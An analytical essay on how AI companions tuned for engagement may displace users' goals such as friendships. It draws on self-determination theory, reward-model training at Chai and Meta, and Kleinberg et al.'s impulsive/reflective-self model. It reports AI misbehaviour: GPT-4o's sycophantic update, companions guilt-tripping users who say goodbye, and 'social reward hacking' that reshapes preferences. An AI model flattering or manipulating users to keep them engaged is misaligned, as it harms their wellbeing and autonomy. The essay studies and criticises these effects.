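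Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard methods of training AI assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. In the paper's model, the AI's actions can change both the situation and the person's cognitive state (their preferences, beliefs and emotions). Each cognitive state has its own way of scoring what happens. The difficulty arises when no single way for the AI to behave is best by all the scores the person might come to use.

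In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first exposure scores minus 100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores plus 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will choose to convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement over time come close to doing this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, including whatever the system has led them to want.

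Judging everything by the preferences people start with doesn't solve the problem. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system designed to serve his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a fault in each. Applied to Paul's companion, the objectives and their faults are roughly as follows:

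| What the companion tries to satisfy | What could go wrong for Paul |
|---|---|
| His preferences at each moment | The companion does better by turning him into someone content to stay in |
| His preferences at the end | Any influence is acceptable if he ends up approving |
| His preferences at the start | It keeps steering him to his old friends after he has good reason to move on |
| The preferences he would have had at each point without it | It cannot help him to want better things than he would have come to want alone |
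| His preferences at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without it | Almost any conversation might change them, so it may have to do nothing |
| His preferences at this moment, with no regard to later ones | It may still please him now at a later cost, and it is poor at anything slow |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set he could come to have, each of which must rate the companion at least as good as inaction | If the sets disagree enough, only inaction qualifies |

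Carroll and colleagues also show that the same scores can fit a case where the influence seems welcome. A therapist who gets a patient to face a feared situation might produce the same pattern as Bob's conspiracy theories, with distress first and approval later. So we can't tell from the scores alone whether Paul's new outlook is a loss. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of what makes help acceptable.

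Later work on relationships with AI makes the difficulty more pressing. Kirk and colleagues argue that emotional closeness makes people more open to influence, so the relationship shapes both what users want and how they judge what they get. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that serve a short-term objective, such as longer conversations, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. They think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. If they are right, showing that nobody set out to manipulate Paul isn't enough to clear his companion.

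Christman (1991) proposed in *Autonomy and Personal History* that whether a desire is one's own depends on how it came about. On this view, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and their reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman later made "non-alienation" central, in work that Quante (2012) examines in *Autonomous by default*. The question then is roughly whether the person would disown the desire if they saw how they came to have it.

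Mele supports the historical approach with a thought experiment about two philosophers. Ann has become devoted to her work through years of her own choices. Beth is easygoing until her dean has her brainwashed overnight to share Ann's values exactly. The two now endorse the same things to the same degree, so a theory based only on their present desires cannot distinguish them. Most readers think Beth's devotion is not her own, at least at first, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control what she values.

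One of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed had left a religion and credited the companion's influence. Two different histories could produce such a change. In one, a believer argues about doctrine with a companion for months, notices their views changing and is content to go on. In the other, the companion becomes a little more affectionate whenever the believer expresses a doubt, and the believer would have stopped if they had noticed. The first change passes Christman's test and the second fails it, even if both people are now equally sincere and at peace with the decision.

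The test is harder to apply to Paul because nobody brainwashed him. His outlook shifted over hundreds of pleasant conversations, much as a new group of friends might have shifted it. People rarely notice such a change as it happens, so we have to guess whether he would have resisted it if he had noticed. He may also do much of his reflecting in conversation with the companion. If he asks it whether he was wrong to let his friends go, and its training has inclined it to agree with him, its answer may itself inhibit his self-reflection.

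A historical test still does better than asking Paul now or deferring to the man he was two years ago. It also gives him something specific to consider, which is whether he would have gone along with how the companion responded whenever he mentioned seeing a friend, had he seen the pattern. Kirk and colleagues similarly call for systems that help users recognise dynamics "they would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them".

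### Giving up a goal for good reason

People also drop goals because they have learned something. Suppose Paul, who no longer drinks, does meet two of his old friends for dinner and finds that drinking was most of what they had in common. He talks it over with his companion and decides to stop trying. He wanted the friendships because he thought they would be good, and he now has evidence that they wouldn't be. A companion that kept urging him to call would be serving a goal he no longer has.

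Afterwards he may join a choir or talk to the companion every night, but either way he gave up the goal because of what he found out about it.

In a less comfortable version, Paul never has the dinner, and after a year of not calling his friends, he concludes that they had grown apart anyway. The philosopher Jon Elster named this kind of adjustment after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Unlike the fox, Paul could reach his friends, but the first call would be unpleasant and the companion is always available, so he has a strong incentive to decide that they weren't worth the trouble. If a friend calls unexpectedly to suggest meeting on Saturday and Paul is delighted, he probably didn't give up the goal for the reason he gave.

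### Losing the time, the need or the commitment

Displacement can mean that a person loses the time they would have spent on a goal, the need that drove it, or their commitment to it. These losses often occur together, but they produce different evidence and require different explanations.

The simplest way for a goal to be displaced is for it to lose time. Paul has perhaps four free evenings a week, and if he spends three with the companion, one is left for everything else. He may miss his friends and care about them as much as before. Whether the companion has displaced his friendships depends on what he would otherwise have done. If he would have spent those three evenings watching television, it has taken no time from his friends. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence by comparison with how the person would have developed had the system done nothing.

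A person can also stop pursuing a goal because they no longer feel the need that drove it. Loneliness is one of the things that leads people to call their friends. If the companion eases Paul's loneliness, he may not call them even on a free evening, because nothing prompts him to. He would still say that his friends matter to him, and mean it. SDT bears on whether an evening with a companion meets the need for relatedness or only quiets the feeling that the need is unmet.

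When Paul loses the commitment, he no longer thinks that having his friends back is important. In SDT's terms this would be internalisation in reverse, because a value he had made his own is no longer his. This loss is also the hardest to detect by asking him, because he will report no conflict. A user who has lost only time or need can still complain that things haven't gone as he wanted, but one who has lost the commitment has nothing to complain about unless he looks at how he lost it.

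Suppose the company shuts the companion down. If Paul had lost only the time, he has his evenings back and may well start calling his friends. If the companion had been easing his loneliness, he may have a few bad weeks before he calls. If he has stopped caring about the friendships, he will look for another companion. People don't fit these cases so neatly, and a man who has not phoned anyone for two years may find that his friends no longer expect to hear from him, whatever he now wants.

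### From apps to companions

With these notions in place, the argument that runs from behaviour-change apps to companions has four premises.

1. A person can enjoy an activity without its serving any goal they endorse on reflection, and can endorse a goal without enjoying what it takes to pursue it.
2. Measures of engagement, such as session length, messages sent and return visits, record how much people use a companion and do not show which of these attitudes lies behind the use.
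3. A company that selects or trains a companion by such measures will therefore tend to make it more enjoyable, whether or not it serves the goals its users endorse.
4. As people use the companion more, it takes time from some of those goals, relieves the needs that drove them or weakens users' commitment to them.

Companions tuned for engagement will therefore tend to displace goals their users endorse, even when the users enjoy the companions and nobody has coerced or deceived anyone.

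The first premise is secure. Research on apps and exercise supports it, and so does the ordinary experience of practising scales. The second is nearly true by definition, though a company that collected other information could do better.

The third needs more than the first two provide. People use things they enjoy, but they also use things out of habit, guilt or craving, and tuning for engagement could strengthen any of those. It could in principle favour endorsed goals as well, if users stayed loyal to a companion that got them out of the house. But if Paul sees his friends three nights a week, he has fewer evenings left to talk to his companion, so tuning for engagement seems more likely to work against such goals.

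The argument depends most on the fourth premise, an empirical claim that the other three don't guarantee. A user might spend only time they would otherwise have wasted, or might have no endorsed goals that compete with the companion. The people Lee and colleagues interviewed would say that the companion is one of their goals.

### Where the comparison with apps breaks down

An AI companion often has no stated target behaviour against which researchers can check its effects. The user may have come for help with a job application, and may have wanted several things since. Paul at least told himself that the conversations were practice. Many users will have made no such statement, and a researcher who supplies a goal for them, for instance by assuming that everybody ought to want more human company, may mistake a contented user for a harmed one.

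Apps and companions also fail in opposite ways, because people give up apps but keep using companions. If enjoyment sustains use as poorly as critics of engagement-focused apps believe, people should largely tire of companions on their own, and Paul should have been bored by the third month. Anyone who worries about both has to explain why enjoyment would last with companions but fade with apps. A companion can respond to what Paul said that day, which a step counter can't. That difference may be enough, but this is an additional claim that the research on apps does not establish.

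People may also stay with their companions for reasons other than enjoyment. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users found that their companions had changed for the worse. Lee and colleagues report that these disruptions rarely ended the relationships. People wrote and pruned long documents to preserve their companion's memories, adjusted instructions and moved the companion to other companies' models. Much of this sounds like a chore, and people who do it are less like players of a fun game than like the violinist who practises because the orchestra matters to her. An analysis that starts by contrasting an enjoyable companion with a valued goal may therefore not fit them.

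The last difficulty is that SDT does not include the claim that enjoying one thing makes people value another less. Explaining how Paul's enjoyable evenings lead him to neglect his friends therefore requires another premise. The simplest is that he can't spend the same evening on both. That would explain his lost time without SDT, and it would apply equally to chess. SDT can contribute more if the companion has also relieved the loneliness that used to make him call his friends, or changed his mind about whether they are worth calling.

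## Why tuning for engagement cannot tell enjoyment from endorsement

A company that runs an AI companion may not know whether Paul wants his friends back, but it knows how many messages he sent last night and whether he returned this evening. It uses records like these to tune the companion's replies for engagement. The argument about displacement assumes that such records do not show why he stays, and that a company relying on them will keep him talking whether or not that serves his goals.

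### From chat logs to replies

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described how Chai Research did this for an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a fairly small language model that they had trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

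The app first logged whether users wrote back after each reply, pressed a button to get a different one, or, when asked, gave a rating of one to four stars. This produced 50 million partial conversations. The researchers labelled a reply engaging if the user kept talking, and not engaging if the conversation ended there or soon after. They used these labels to train a second, much smaller model, called a reward model, to estimate how likely a user was to carry on after a given reply. After that, the chatbot drafted four replies to each user message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

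Suppose Paul tells his AI companion that he might call an old friend on Saturday. One draft reply wishes him luck and says goodnight, and another asks how he and the friend met. The app sends the question because it scores drafts by how likely he is to answer. Nobody has decided to keep him from calling, and talking about the friend might even help him do it, but the question would get the same score if it didn't help.

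Finally, the company ran A/B tests, randomly giving some users the new version and others the old one. The best reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%, measured in messages per session. In a separate 30-day test, they increased the share of new users still active on day 30 by about 30%. Irvine and colleagues reasoned that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and come back more often. That is plausible, but people may also talk longer for other reasons.

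Even these two measures of engagement did not always favour the same chatbot. The 30-day test compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that barely lengthened conversations improved retention twice as much as the one that lengthened them most. Conversation length also changed for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot said, falling 3% when the researchers delayed replies by one second.

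### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Meta has since described a much larger version of this process in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that users can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase the "breadth" of engagement, which reflects how regularly people use the characters, and its "depth", which is how much they use them when they do. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions on live users for a week each. Seven of the eight increased both measures, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

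Their main reward came from a model that learned to predict which of two replies trained annotators would choose as more engaging. The team found the logs too noisy for this. It also trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and used it with a model of thumbs-up reactions to help select training examples. The annotators saw the character's description, the conversation and the candidate replies, so they could not have known that Paul wanted the conversation as practice for calling his friends unless he had mentioned it. Meta did classify conversations by what the user seemed to want, but as one of several ways to keep its training data representative.

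The reward model preferred the twelfth version's replies to the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but depth of use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against an imperfect reward model, and they now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning. They noticed this mistake because people used the characters less. If a version had increased use by keeping people from things they cared about more, it would have looked like a success in the usage figures. The team also monitored safety, tone and unnecessary refusals, but none of the measures they describe would have shown what users had given up.

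Meta also tests its assistants on live users. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li and Nath (2026) call such experiments "the decision standard for user engagement". There are too few users to test every change this way, so Li and Nath checked predictions made in advance against 489 comparisons from 27 experiments on a Meta assistant. They concluded that the predictions could help decide which versions to test first. Much less is public about how other companies tune their companions, and Nie and colleagues describe the development of conversational models as "largely opaque".

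In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. It began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

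A thumbs-up records approval of a reply, not how much someone uses the product, so this was not purely a case of engagement optimisation. It shows that asking people whether they like a reply can also mislead a company. Someone might enjoy hearing that he was right to stop speaking to his brother, and give the reply a thumbs-up, without wanting a companion that encourages family quarrels. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

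### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a company could make the same mistake even if it cared only about its users' happiness rather than profit. The paper compares such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away.

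In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and goes through a series of items such as posts or videos. For Paul, an item could be one exchange of messages. After each exchange, there is a probability p that something in it appeals to his impulsive self, in which case he continues without thinking about it. Otherwise his reflective self decides whether to continue. After each exchange, there is also a probability q that his reflective self has more to gain from the next one. While it is still gaining, each exchange is worth v to him on average. Each exchange also takes time he could have spent on something else, which would have been worth W to him. Kleinberg and colleagues judge his welfare by the reflective self.

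A session then has two parts. The first lasts until his reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average, and he gains v − W from each. In the second, he gets nothing more from the conversation but stays for as long as his impulsive self keeps responding. This takes another p/(1 − p) exchanges on average, and he loses W on each. Adding the two parts together gives:

Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

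Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.9 and p is 0.5. On average, Paul has ten worthwhile exchanges, which give him 5 in total, and then one more that reduces that total by 1. So the session lasts 11 exchanges and is worth 4 to him. The table shows what happens if the company changes the companion in different ways.

| Change to the companion | p | q | v | Expected length | Net value |
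|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 14 | 1 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0.5 | 12/13 | 1.5 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Worthwhile for longer, but less so each time | 0.5 | 12/13 | 1.2 | 14 | 1.6 |
| As hard to stop as Paul will accept | 5/6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 15 | 0 |

Three of the changes lengthen the average session from 11 exchanges to 14. One makes Paul better off and two make him worse off, but a company that looked only at average session length would consider all three equally successful. The fourth row, where v falls to 1.2, describes a slower companion, which might spend an hour helping him draft a message to a friend when ten minutes would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must be harder to stop using, or hold the reflective self's interest for longer while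 giving less value per item, or both.

The last row shows the limit for a user with foresight. Paul's reflective self also decides whether to open the app, based partly on how long he is likely to stay. If p rises above 5/6, he expects a session to leave him worse off, so he stops using the companion. The company would see his sessions grow from 11 exchanges to 15 and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this may be why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts. They also prove that if p is the only thing a company can change, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of zero.

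The warmth that keeps Paul talking may also make the conversation better, so a companion that is hard to stop is not necessarily bad for its user. If v is 1.5 + p, the session is worth most to him when p is about 0.68. Up to that point, making the companion more compelling would help him. Beyond it, sessions would keep getting longer while their value to him fell, reaching zero when p is about 0.93. The company could not tell from session length alone when p had passed 0.68.

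The two selves don't correspond to SDT's distinction between enjoying something and valuing it. Paul's reflective self may enjoy the conversation too, and v can include that pleasure. The goals he endorses on reflection affect W more, because he could use the evening to get in touch with a friend. Neither v nor W appears in the formula for expected length, so as long as Paul thinks a session is worth starting, we can't tell from its length what he gave up for it.

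His estimate of W may also be wrong, although Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can judge accurately whether a session is worthwhile. Suppose he sets W at 1 because the alternative that comes to mind is television. If he thought about what his free evenings could do for his friendships, he would set it at 1.6. The first session in the table would then be worth −2.6 to him instead of 4, but he would still start it and stay for 11 exchanges on average. He enjoys the evening but would not endorse it on reflection, and his session looks the same as that of a user who would endorse it.

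### Present bias and habit

Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, could explain Paul's evenings without SDT. Suppose messaging an old friend would bring him 6 units of awkwardness, and the dinner it might lead to would bring 10 units of enjoyment. If he halves the value of anything in the future, tonight he weighs 6 units of awkwardness against 5 of enjoyment and puts it off. When he thinks about next Sunday, both are in the future, so he weighs 3 against 5 and sincerely plans to send the message. On Sunday he faces the same choice as tonight. He could do this for five months without caring any less about his friends, especially if the companion offers something pleasant straight away. If each evening with it also makes the next one more likely, habit will strengthen the effect.

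Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested for both with about 2,000 American adults. An app on their phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. This group used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less per day than the control group. They still used them 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. We would expect this if their use was partly habit.

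To measure self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. People with no self-control problem would have little reason to restrict themselves in advance. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Using an economic model fitted to these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, accounted for 31% of the time people spent on the apps.

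Participants also seemed to know about the habit without acting on it. They predicted quite accurately how long the effect of the payments would last. But when told of the payments three weeks in advance, they hardly cut down early, although doing so would have made the money easier to earn. Paul may likewise have tonight's conversation even though he knows it will make tomorrow's harder to resist.

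This is a serious rival to SDT. It explains how someone can sincerely want one thing and repeatedly do another, and it has better experimental support than the claim that enjoying a tool displaces a valued goal. If Paul has lost only time, present bias and habit may be the whole explanation. But we can't assume the 31% applies to companions, because the experiment took place in 2020 and studied social media, video and browsing among people who had volunteered to have their phones monitored. The effect also varied widely. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

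Present bias also assumes that talking to the companion is rewarding now and that friendship matters later. SDT might explain why the conversations are rewarding, and whether the friendship will still matter to Paul next year. Offering him a limit of two evenings a week with the companion, starting next month, would be one way to separate the explanations. If present bias is the problem, he should be glad to accept, because he would not be giving up anything tonight. Present bias would not explain a refusal, which could mean that he values the evenings more than he admits or no longer cares as much about his friends.

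The policy brief makes a similar distinction between features of social media. Some are entertaining enough that people would choose in advance to use them more, while others make people want to limit their own use. Both kinds increase the time people spend, and Allcott and colleagues call for more research on how to tell them apart.

### When the product is a conversation partner

Kleinberg and colleagues designed their model for feeds of posts and videos, and some of its assumptions fit a companion poorly. They assume that each item is independent of the ones before it, but in a conversation each reply depends on what Paul has just said and perhaps on what he said last month. If the companion remembers that he likes talking about his old band, it can bring it up whenever he seems to be losing interest. This might make the conversation better for him or just harder to leave.

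Paul also has to do more than someone watching videos that play automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to users who must choose the next video themselves. They assume that having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, though an attractive preview can draw it in again. Writing a message takes more effort than choosing a video, so Paul's reflective self may get more chances to end the session than it would on a feed. A companion that ends its replies with questions might remove some of those chances.

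He may also stay for a reason other than enjoyment or endorsement. Leaving in the middle of a conversation can feel rude, even with a machine. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) documents that some companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or by applying other emotional pressure. In the logs, staying out of guilt would look the same as staying for enjoyment.

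The model also treats the user's preferences as fixed. If Paul's conversations with the companion lead him to think his friends were never very good ones, his estimate of W will fall and each session will seem more worthwhile.

### Whether retention rewards lasting value

Many companies care less about session length than about whether people return and keep paying. A user who regrets the time he spends on a product can cancel, so a company that wants long-term subscribers has a reason to give them something they value. Chai's results offer some support for this, since avoiding replies that users rejected improved retention more than prolonging conversations did. Kleinberg and colleagues also accept that the number of people who choose to use a product gives information about its value that session length does not. If sessions get longer while fewer people come back, the product has probably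 become harder to stop using and less worthwhile.

But retention shows only that people expect to gain something by returning, not how much. In the worked example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the value of Paul's session from 4 to 1, and he still comes back every night. The participants in the 2020 experiment were still using social media, although about 40% of them wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth. They may well have been right to stay, because people can overuse something that still benefits them overall. A company that looked only at retention would have no reason to help them cut back.

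Retention is also hard to train on directly. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, tried this with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They used simulated users to continue 1,500 real conversations, chose the best of four replies at each turn by various criteria, and used another model to predict whether the user would return. Choosing replies by their expected effect on return produced only about half the gain of choosing them by a mixture of 26 signals. Any single reply has very little effect on whether someone comes back in a week, so a company that wants retention has to reward something more immediate.

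Choosing replies only for how likely the user was to agree with them produced 95% of the mixture's gain in predicted retention. The simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as opening up less, not feeling better. Choosing replies for signs of therapeutic progress, such as a new insight or a commitment to change, hardly affected predicted retention. The researchers trust these predictions to rank the methods but not to show the size of the differences. Still, the ranking suggests that a company trying to improve retention could easily end up with an agreeable companion that does little for its users.

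The live test was more encouraging. Zhu and colleagues trained a version of Ash on the mixture, which included signs of progress and signs that users liked the chatbot. They compared it with the existing version for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned after a week was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version. Its users also expressed more insight and more often showed signs of becoming active in their lives. Retention and benefit can improve together, at least on a product that people use to feel better. But the researchers had deliberately rewarded signs of benefit, and they chose the weights by hand after finding that simpler rewards went wrong. Companies could similarly train companions on measures of what users endorse, if they could collect those measures reliably.

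Retention may be least informative about people like Paul. Suppose the company makes the companion so hard to stop using that p reaches 0.9. A user with good alternatives (W = 1) would now lose 4 by starting a session, so he leaves. Someone whose alternatives are worth only 0.5 would still gain 5.5, so she stays. The users who remain will tend to be those with the worst alternatives, and the company may take their continued use as a sign that the companion is good.

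Kleinberg and colleagues also treat each user's alternatives as fixed, but Paul's may get worse because he uses the companion. The longer he goes without calling, the more awkward the first call becomes, and the less likely his friends are to invite him anywhere. If W falls from 1 to 0.8, the value to him of the first session in the table rises from 4 to 6.2, although the companion has not improved. He would have more reason to renew his subscription each month, and he could be right that the conversation was the best thing available to him that evening.

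## Needs met in the conversation and unmet in the rest of life

Paul could be right every evening that talking to his companion is the best thing available to him, and still end the year lonelier than he began it. SDT could explain this by the three basic psychological needs, autonomy, competence and relatedness, rather than by the difference between enjoying and valuing. The conversations may meet these needs well while the rest of his life meets them less and less.

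### The METUX model

Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, point out that "supporting autonomy" can mean very different things. A program might do it by offering more settings, and a self-driving car might do it by letting someone with poor sight travel alone. Their model, METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), therefore asks about the needs separately at six levels. Applied to Paul, it looks like this:

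| Level | What the model asks | Paul and his companion |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Did the person take up the product willingly, expecting to be able to use it? | He wanted company and practice, and nobody pressed him |
| Interface | Do the controls give a sense of choice and competence? | He can change the subject or stop at any time, and everything works |
| Task | Do the things people do with the product satisfy their needs? | When he talks about his day, he expresses himself well and feels heard |
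| Behaviour | Does the product help with the activity it exists to support? | He feels no more willing or able to phone a friend |
| Life | How does it affect the person's needs overall? | He feels cut off from people, and his evenings don't go where he wants |
| Society | How does it affect everyone, including people who don't use it? | His friends have one fewer person to invite |

Paul would rate the companion highly at the first three levels and poorly at the next two. Peters and colleagues warn about products that are "need-satisfying at one level but need-frustrating at another", and they equate this pattern with addiction. Their example is a casual game so satisfying that people neglect their relationships and feel less able to make decisions that fit their values.

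"Addiction" is a strong word for Paul's evenings, and "frustration" may be too. In SDT, a need is frustrated when something actively undermines it, as when classmates shut a student out. Nobody has shut Paul out; he just doesn't see anyone. But researchers also treat feeling isolated as a sign of frustration, so his need for connection might score as both unmet and frustrated.

The behaviour level is also hard to apply to companions that have no target behaviour. Peters and colleagues make an exception for games, because people usually play a game for its own sake and not to get better at something else. People who talk to a companion only for company are also doing it for its own sake, so a problem could be detected only at the life level.

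In 2023, researchers published revised questionnaires for four of the levels (interface, task, behaviour and life) after testing them on 1,521 participants across two studies. In the larger study, people rated Facebook, TikTok, or an online learning platform (Blackboard or Moodle). Some reported the conflict the model describes. Among TikTok users, 9% scored above the midpoint for both autonomy satisfaction at the interface and autonomy frustration in life, compared with 5% of Facebook users. For competence, the figures were 7% for TikTok and 10% for Facebook.

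The pattern exists in a minority of users, but it may have little to do with overuse. It also appeared for autonomy in 5% of Blackboard users, and few students are likely to find Blackboard hard to stop using. Those users may have resented having to use it. People who said a product satisfied their needs also rated it more highly, but how often they used it was at best weakly related to how well their needs were met in life as a whole.

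The interface questionnaire would need rewriting for companions. It leaves out relatedness because buttons and menus don't make anyone feel close to other people, but Paul feels close to the companion he is using.

### Need density

METUX describes the conflict between levels but not who is most likely to experience it. Rigby and Ryan proposed an answer for video games in 2011, the need density hypothesis. *Time Well-Spent* (Rigby and Ryan, 2016) explains that games satisfy needs with "an immediacy, consistency, and density unmatched in most other settings". People whose needs are rarely met in daily life, perhaps because their job gives them no control or they are left out at school, are especially likely to overuse games. Rigby and Ryan add that such people are generally less able to regulate what they do in line with their own values, which makes the pull of games harder for them to resist.

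A companion fits this description at least as well as a game does. It answers Paul within seconds, at any hour, and is nearly always kind, while a friend may take three days to reply and then cancel.

Early tests with gamers had mixed results. In *Satisfaction and frustration of basic psychological needs in the real world*, Allen and Anderson (2018) found that university students were most at risk of problematic gaming when games satisfied their needs and the rest of life did not. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) found no such combined effect among 14- and 15-year-olds, and Bender and Gentile (2020) found none among undergraduates.

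Bradt, Vermote and colleagues (2024), in *Are Video Games and School Conflictual or Complementary Contexts for Affording Psychological Need Fulfillment?*, surveyed 309 Belgian teenagers who played every day, nearly all of them boys. Those whose needs were better satisfied in games than at school reported more problematic gaming and more disengagement and exhaustion at school. The researchers took this as support for need density. But teenagers whose needs were frustrated at school and who got little from games also reported more problematic gaming, and need satisfaction in games was not, by itself, related to problematic gaming. Unhappiness at school might explain most of the pattern, whatever the games were like.

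On a five-point scale, the teenagers in the survey rated their need satisfaction at 3.95 in games and 3.85 at school. The difference was not significant, which counts against the assumption that games satisfy needs better than ordinary life does. Teenagers who reported more need satisfaction in games also tended to report more at school.

A better test would follow people over time and record what they do. *All BANG, little buck* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2026) followed 555 American players, who answered daily questionnaires for 30 days while their Xbox, Steam and Nintendo accounts logged their play. On days when games satisfied players' needs more than usual, players also felt that their needs were better satisfied in life generally. But they were no more likely to play in the 24 hours after those days, or after days when life had frustrated their needs. Considering the two together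 made no meaningful difference.

The researchers then analysed about 100,000 sessions of *PowerWash Simulator*, a game about cleaning things with a pressure washer. They estimated that a session would last about six minutes longer if the player's need satisfaction rose from 1 to 10 on a ten-point scale, but the confidence interval included zero.

Ballou and colleagues also asked the 555 players what they would have done if they hadn't played. In about 40% of the answers, gaming had replaced something important, such as sleep, work or seeing people. Need satisfaction was lower in these cases, but only by 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. It tended to be higher when gaming had replaced a social engagement. This is weak evidence about displacement, because people can only guess what they would otherwise have done, but it does little to support the theory.

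Need density is about who comes to overuse games, perhaps over months or years, so these short-term results don't refute it. But they do suggest that need satisfaction is better at explaining how much people like a product than how much they use it. The meta-analysis of health programmes suggests the same, since behaviour improved with autonomous motivation but not with need satisfaction. Ballou and colleagues suggest that habit and recent rewards may matter more in the short term. If so, Paul's needs might explain why he took to the companion in March, but he might open it tonight out of habit.

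### Surveys and experiments with chatbot users

Most research on these needs in chatbot users relies on self-reports. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China who used AI companions or other conversational AI. The more people felt that the AI satisfied their needs, the more dependent on it they tended to be. After allowing for how human the AI seemed to them, a difference of one standard deviation in need satisfaction went with one of about 0.32 in dependence.

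Some of this may be due to the wording of the questions. One item on need satisfaction asked whether people felt "a genuine sense of connection" with the companion, and one on dependence asked whether the companion really understood them as a person. Someone who agreed with the first would probably agree with the second, whether or not they had trouble putting the phone down.

If need density applies to companions, the link should be stronger for lonely people. It was stronger for them in the full sample, but the difference was no longer significant among the 583 people who used one of five named companion platforms. The survey also could not separate the three needs, because people who scored high on one almost always scored high on the others. The part of the explanation that matters most for Paul is need substitution, in which people who get something from the companion stop seeking it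 elsewhere. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this because the survey did not measure how well users' needs were satisfied offline.

In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions instead. They matched companionship and intimacy to relatedness, help with coping to competence, and reflection on moral or spiritual questions to autonomy. Some people used chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations, roughly as Paul had in mind. The study gives a good idea of what people look for, but it can't show whether their needs were satisfied. It also uses "autonomy" loosely, since in SDT even a chore like washing the dishes can be autonomous if the person endorses doing it.

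Studies of general-purpose chatbots suggest that competence deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of companionship. Students surveyed for *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) reported that the biggest benefit was feeling less incompetent and the smallest was in relatedness. Young adults who answered a questionnaire for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) connected their dependence on chatbots with a decline in their own abilities. Social skills could decline in the same way. If the companion writes Paul's message to an old friend, he may feel capable that evening but less so when the friend replies.

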